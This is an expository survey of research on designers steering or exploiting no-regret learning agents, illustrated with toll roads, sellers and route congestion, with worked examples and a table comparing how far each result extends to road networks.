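During the free period, the toll road builds up a lead over the free alternative. The toll then reduces this lead by 3/4 a day for the first group and 1/2 a day for the second. Drivers in each group keep paying more than the trip is worth to them until the road's lead is gone. The operator collects ½·50 + ¼·150 + ¼·150 = 100, a third more than with a constant toll. No driver has regret at the end, because neither always taking the road nor never taking it would have left them better off.

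The seller can collect almost everything the item is worth to buyers, here 150, by offering more options with carefully timed prices. The seller doesn't need to know how buyers' values are distributed.

Buyers who refuse to pay more than their value are harder to exploit, but they can still lose money. Suppose the operator offers the road at 1/2 from the first day and at 1/4 from day 101. Drivers who value it at 1 gain 0.5 a day from the first offer and 0.75 a day from the second. The second offer's total gain doesn't catch up until day 300, so they pay the higher price throughout, and the operator collects 87.5.

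Braverman and colleagues also construct a learning rule that protects buyers by requiring that they have no regret about not behaving as they would have with a lower value. In the first scheme, drivers with a value of 1/2 end with a net gain of zero. They would have kept 50 if they had stopped on day 200, as the drivers with a value of 1/4 did. A seller facing buyers who make this comparison can do no better in the long run than charge the best constant price.

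### Why no-swap-regret learners resist

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a designer who plays a two-player game against one learner and influences the learner through moves instead of payments. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the designer could get by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other player respond optimally. If the learner has no weakly dominated options, the designer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by repeating a slightly adjusted version of that strategy.

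Against a mean-based learner with three options, the designer can sometimes get more. In each cell of the following example, the designer's payoff comes first:

| Designer's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The designer would like the learner to choose Right while playing Bottom, but a learner who expects Bottom more than half of the time prefers Middle. The designer gets around this in two stages:

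1. For the first half of the game, the designer plays Top. The learner settles on Left, and Middle loses 1 every round.
2. The designer then plays Bottom. Left soon falls behind. Middle gains 1 every round but still has a large loss to make up, so Right, with a total of zero, has the best record until almost the end. The learner chooses it, and the designer gets 2 a round.

Over the whole game, the designer averages about 1 a round. The learner has almost no external regret, since all three totals are at or below zero. The learner's swap regret is about 1/2 a round, because replacing Right with Middle would have gained 1 in every round of the second half.

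A learner with no swap regret cannot lose in this way. In the rounds where the learner chose Right, Right must have been close to a best response to the designer's average play, or switching to another option in all those rounds would have given the learner a higher payoff. The designer could have announced that average play as a fixed strategy, so the designer cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value on average in those rounds. The same argument applies to every other option.

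When players have only two options, if their external regret vanishes, so does their swap regret, so Deng and colleagues conclude that the designer cannot beat the Stackelberg value. This does not contradict the toll-road example, because drivers there value the road differently. If every driver valued it at 1/2, the operator would lose as much during the free period as it later gained by overcharging.

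### Mechanisms that need only regret conditions

Sometimes the designer and the agent are both uncertain about something, such as the weather. Economists usually assume a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) instead uses forecasts that are calibrated, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. The designer chooses each day's policy as if the forecast were a shared prior. Policies may depend on past weather but never on the agent's past actions, so the agent cannot influence tomorrow's policy by acting differently today.

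Ordinary regret conditions are too weak for this, because an agent with inside information can easily do as well as the best fixed response and then use the rest of that information selectively, in ways that hurt the designer. Camara and colleagues therefore require low *counterfactual internal regret*. With this condition, what the agent would have done under other policies counts as evidence of what they know, and they must use that knowledge consistently.

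Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, instead assume that the agent has low swap regret on each set of days that share the same policy and recommendation, and that the agent has no useful information that the designer lacks. They show that the first assumption alone is not enough, even for simple contracts that pay a fixed share of the outcome.

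Collina and colleagues also make the forecasting much easier. With ten possible states and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 forecasts, and full calibration has to hold for each. Their method only requires forecasts to be unbiased across the situations that lead to different policies or recommendations. Their regret bound grows linearly with the number of states instead of exponentially.

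Both mechanisms deal with a single agent, and both have difficulty when that agent is nearly indifferent between actions, because a tiny error in the forecast can change what the agent does. Collina and colleagues avoid this in some settings by choosing policies under which the agent clearly prefers one action or the designer hardly cares which one the agent takes. A congestion toll of 1/4 on A instead makes every traveller indifferent between the routes at the optimum, while the planner cares a great deal about how many take A.

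### Committing to a toll against quantal responders

A logit traveller who looks only at current costs does not build up a preference from past costs that a designer could exploit. The designer's advantage comes from announcing the toll first. Suppose an uncongested toll road saves every driver time worth 0.5. If drivers were best responders, the operator would charge just under 0.5 and everyone would pay. With logit drivers and λ = 10, a toll of 0.49 attracts only 52% of them and raises 0.257. Revenue is highest at a toll of 0.393, which 75% of drivers pay, raising 0.293.

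To find that toll, the operator needs to know λ as well as the drivers' costs. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) splits the problem into learning how the follower's choice probabilities respond to a commitment and then choosing the best commitment given that response. Noise makes the learning easier, because a best responder reveals only which option is better, while logit choice frequencies also reveal by how much. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls this the "blessing of bounded rationality". This advantage depends on followers having short memories, however. The followers in *Responding to Promises* (2024) also take the leader's past strategies into account, so a trial toll could affect their choices after it ends.

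### From two players to a road network

Most of these results come from settings without many travellers who delay one another:

| Result | Where it is proved | Does it cover congestion games? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with vanishing payments (Zhang and colleagues) | Any finite game | Yes, with finitely many players |
| Overcharging after a free period (Braverman and colleagues) | One seller and one buyer | No |
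| Beating the Stackelberg value (Deng and colleagues) | Two-player games | Not with several learners |
| Regret-based mechanisms (Camara and colleagues; Collina and colleagues) | One designer and one agent | No |
| Slowly updated tolls (Maheshwari and colleagues) | Games including nonatomic routing | Yes, starting near the optimum |

Even the first result weakens quickly as the number of drivers grows. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the theorem guarantees average payments below 0.1 for a thousand drivers only if each driver's average regret is below about 0.0000006. If regret falls at a rate of 1/√T, reaching that level would take more than two trillion days. Compensation is due whenever any other driver deviates, which nearly always happens with a thousand drivers. A practical scheme would have to depend on total traffic instead.

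*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) comes closer to road traffic by studying large populations whose rewards depend on how many others do the same thing. This can describe route choice if delays change without sudden jumps. The mediator doesn't know the rewards in advance but observes how many players choose each action. Players must have low regret over every stretch of days, not just the whole history, which excludes the learner in the opening example, who took 150 days to respond. The population then approaches the mediator's target, and average payments approach what a mediator would pay to make that target an equilibrium.

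That amount may be too high. In the two-route example, the best split puts a quarter of the traffic on A. This is not an equilibrium, so the planner must keep paying to maintain it. With payments alone, that costs 1/4 for every traveller on B, or 3/16 a day, and saves 1/16 in delay. More generally, a subsidy of s on B costs s(1/2 + s) and saves only s(1/2 − s) in delay, so no subsidy is worthwhile if the planner counts payments as a cost. A toll produces the same split and raises money.

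Congestion also makes it harder to lure drivers with a free period. In the two-route example, drivers crowd onto route A when it is free until its delay reaches 1/2, the same as B's. Once traffic has settled, A builds up no lead over B that an operator could exploit later.

The buyers in Braverman and colleagues' model learn the price only after they bid, whereas drivers can usually read the toll before they choose. Suppose the planner charges 1/2 for A on odd days and nothing on even days. Travellers who use multiplicative weights with small steps and ignore the posted toll respond to the average toll of 1/4, and about a quarter of them take A every day. But anyone who reads the posted toll would take A only on free days. Once everyone does so, A is empty on odd days and carries half the traffic on even days. The average delay is then 1/2 on both days, the same as with no toll.
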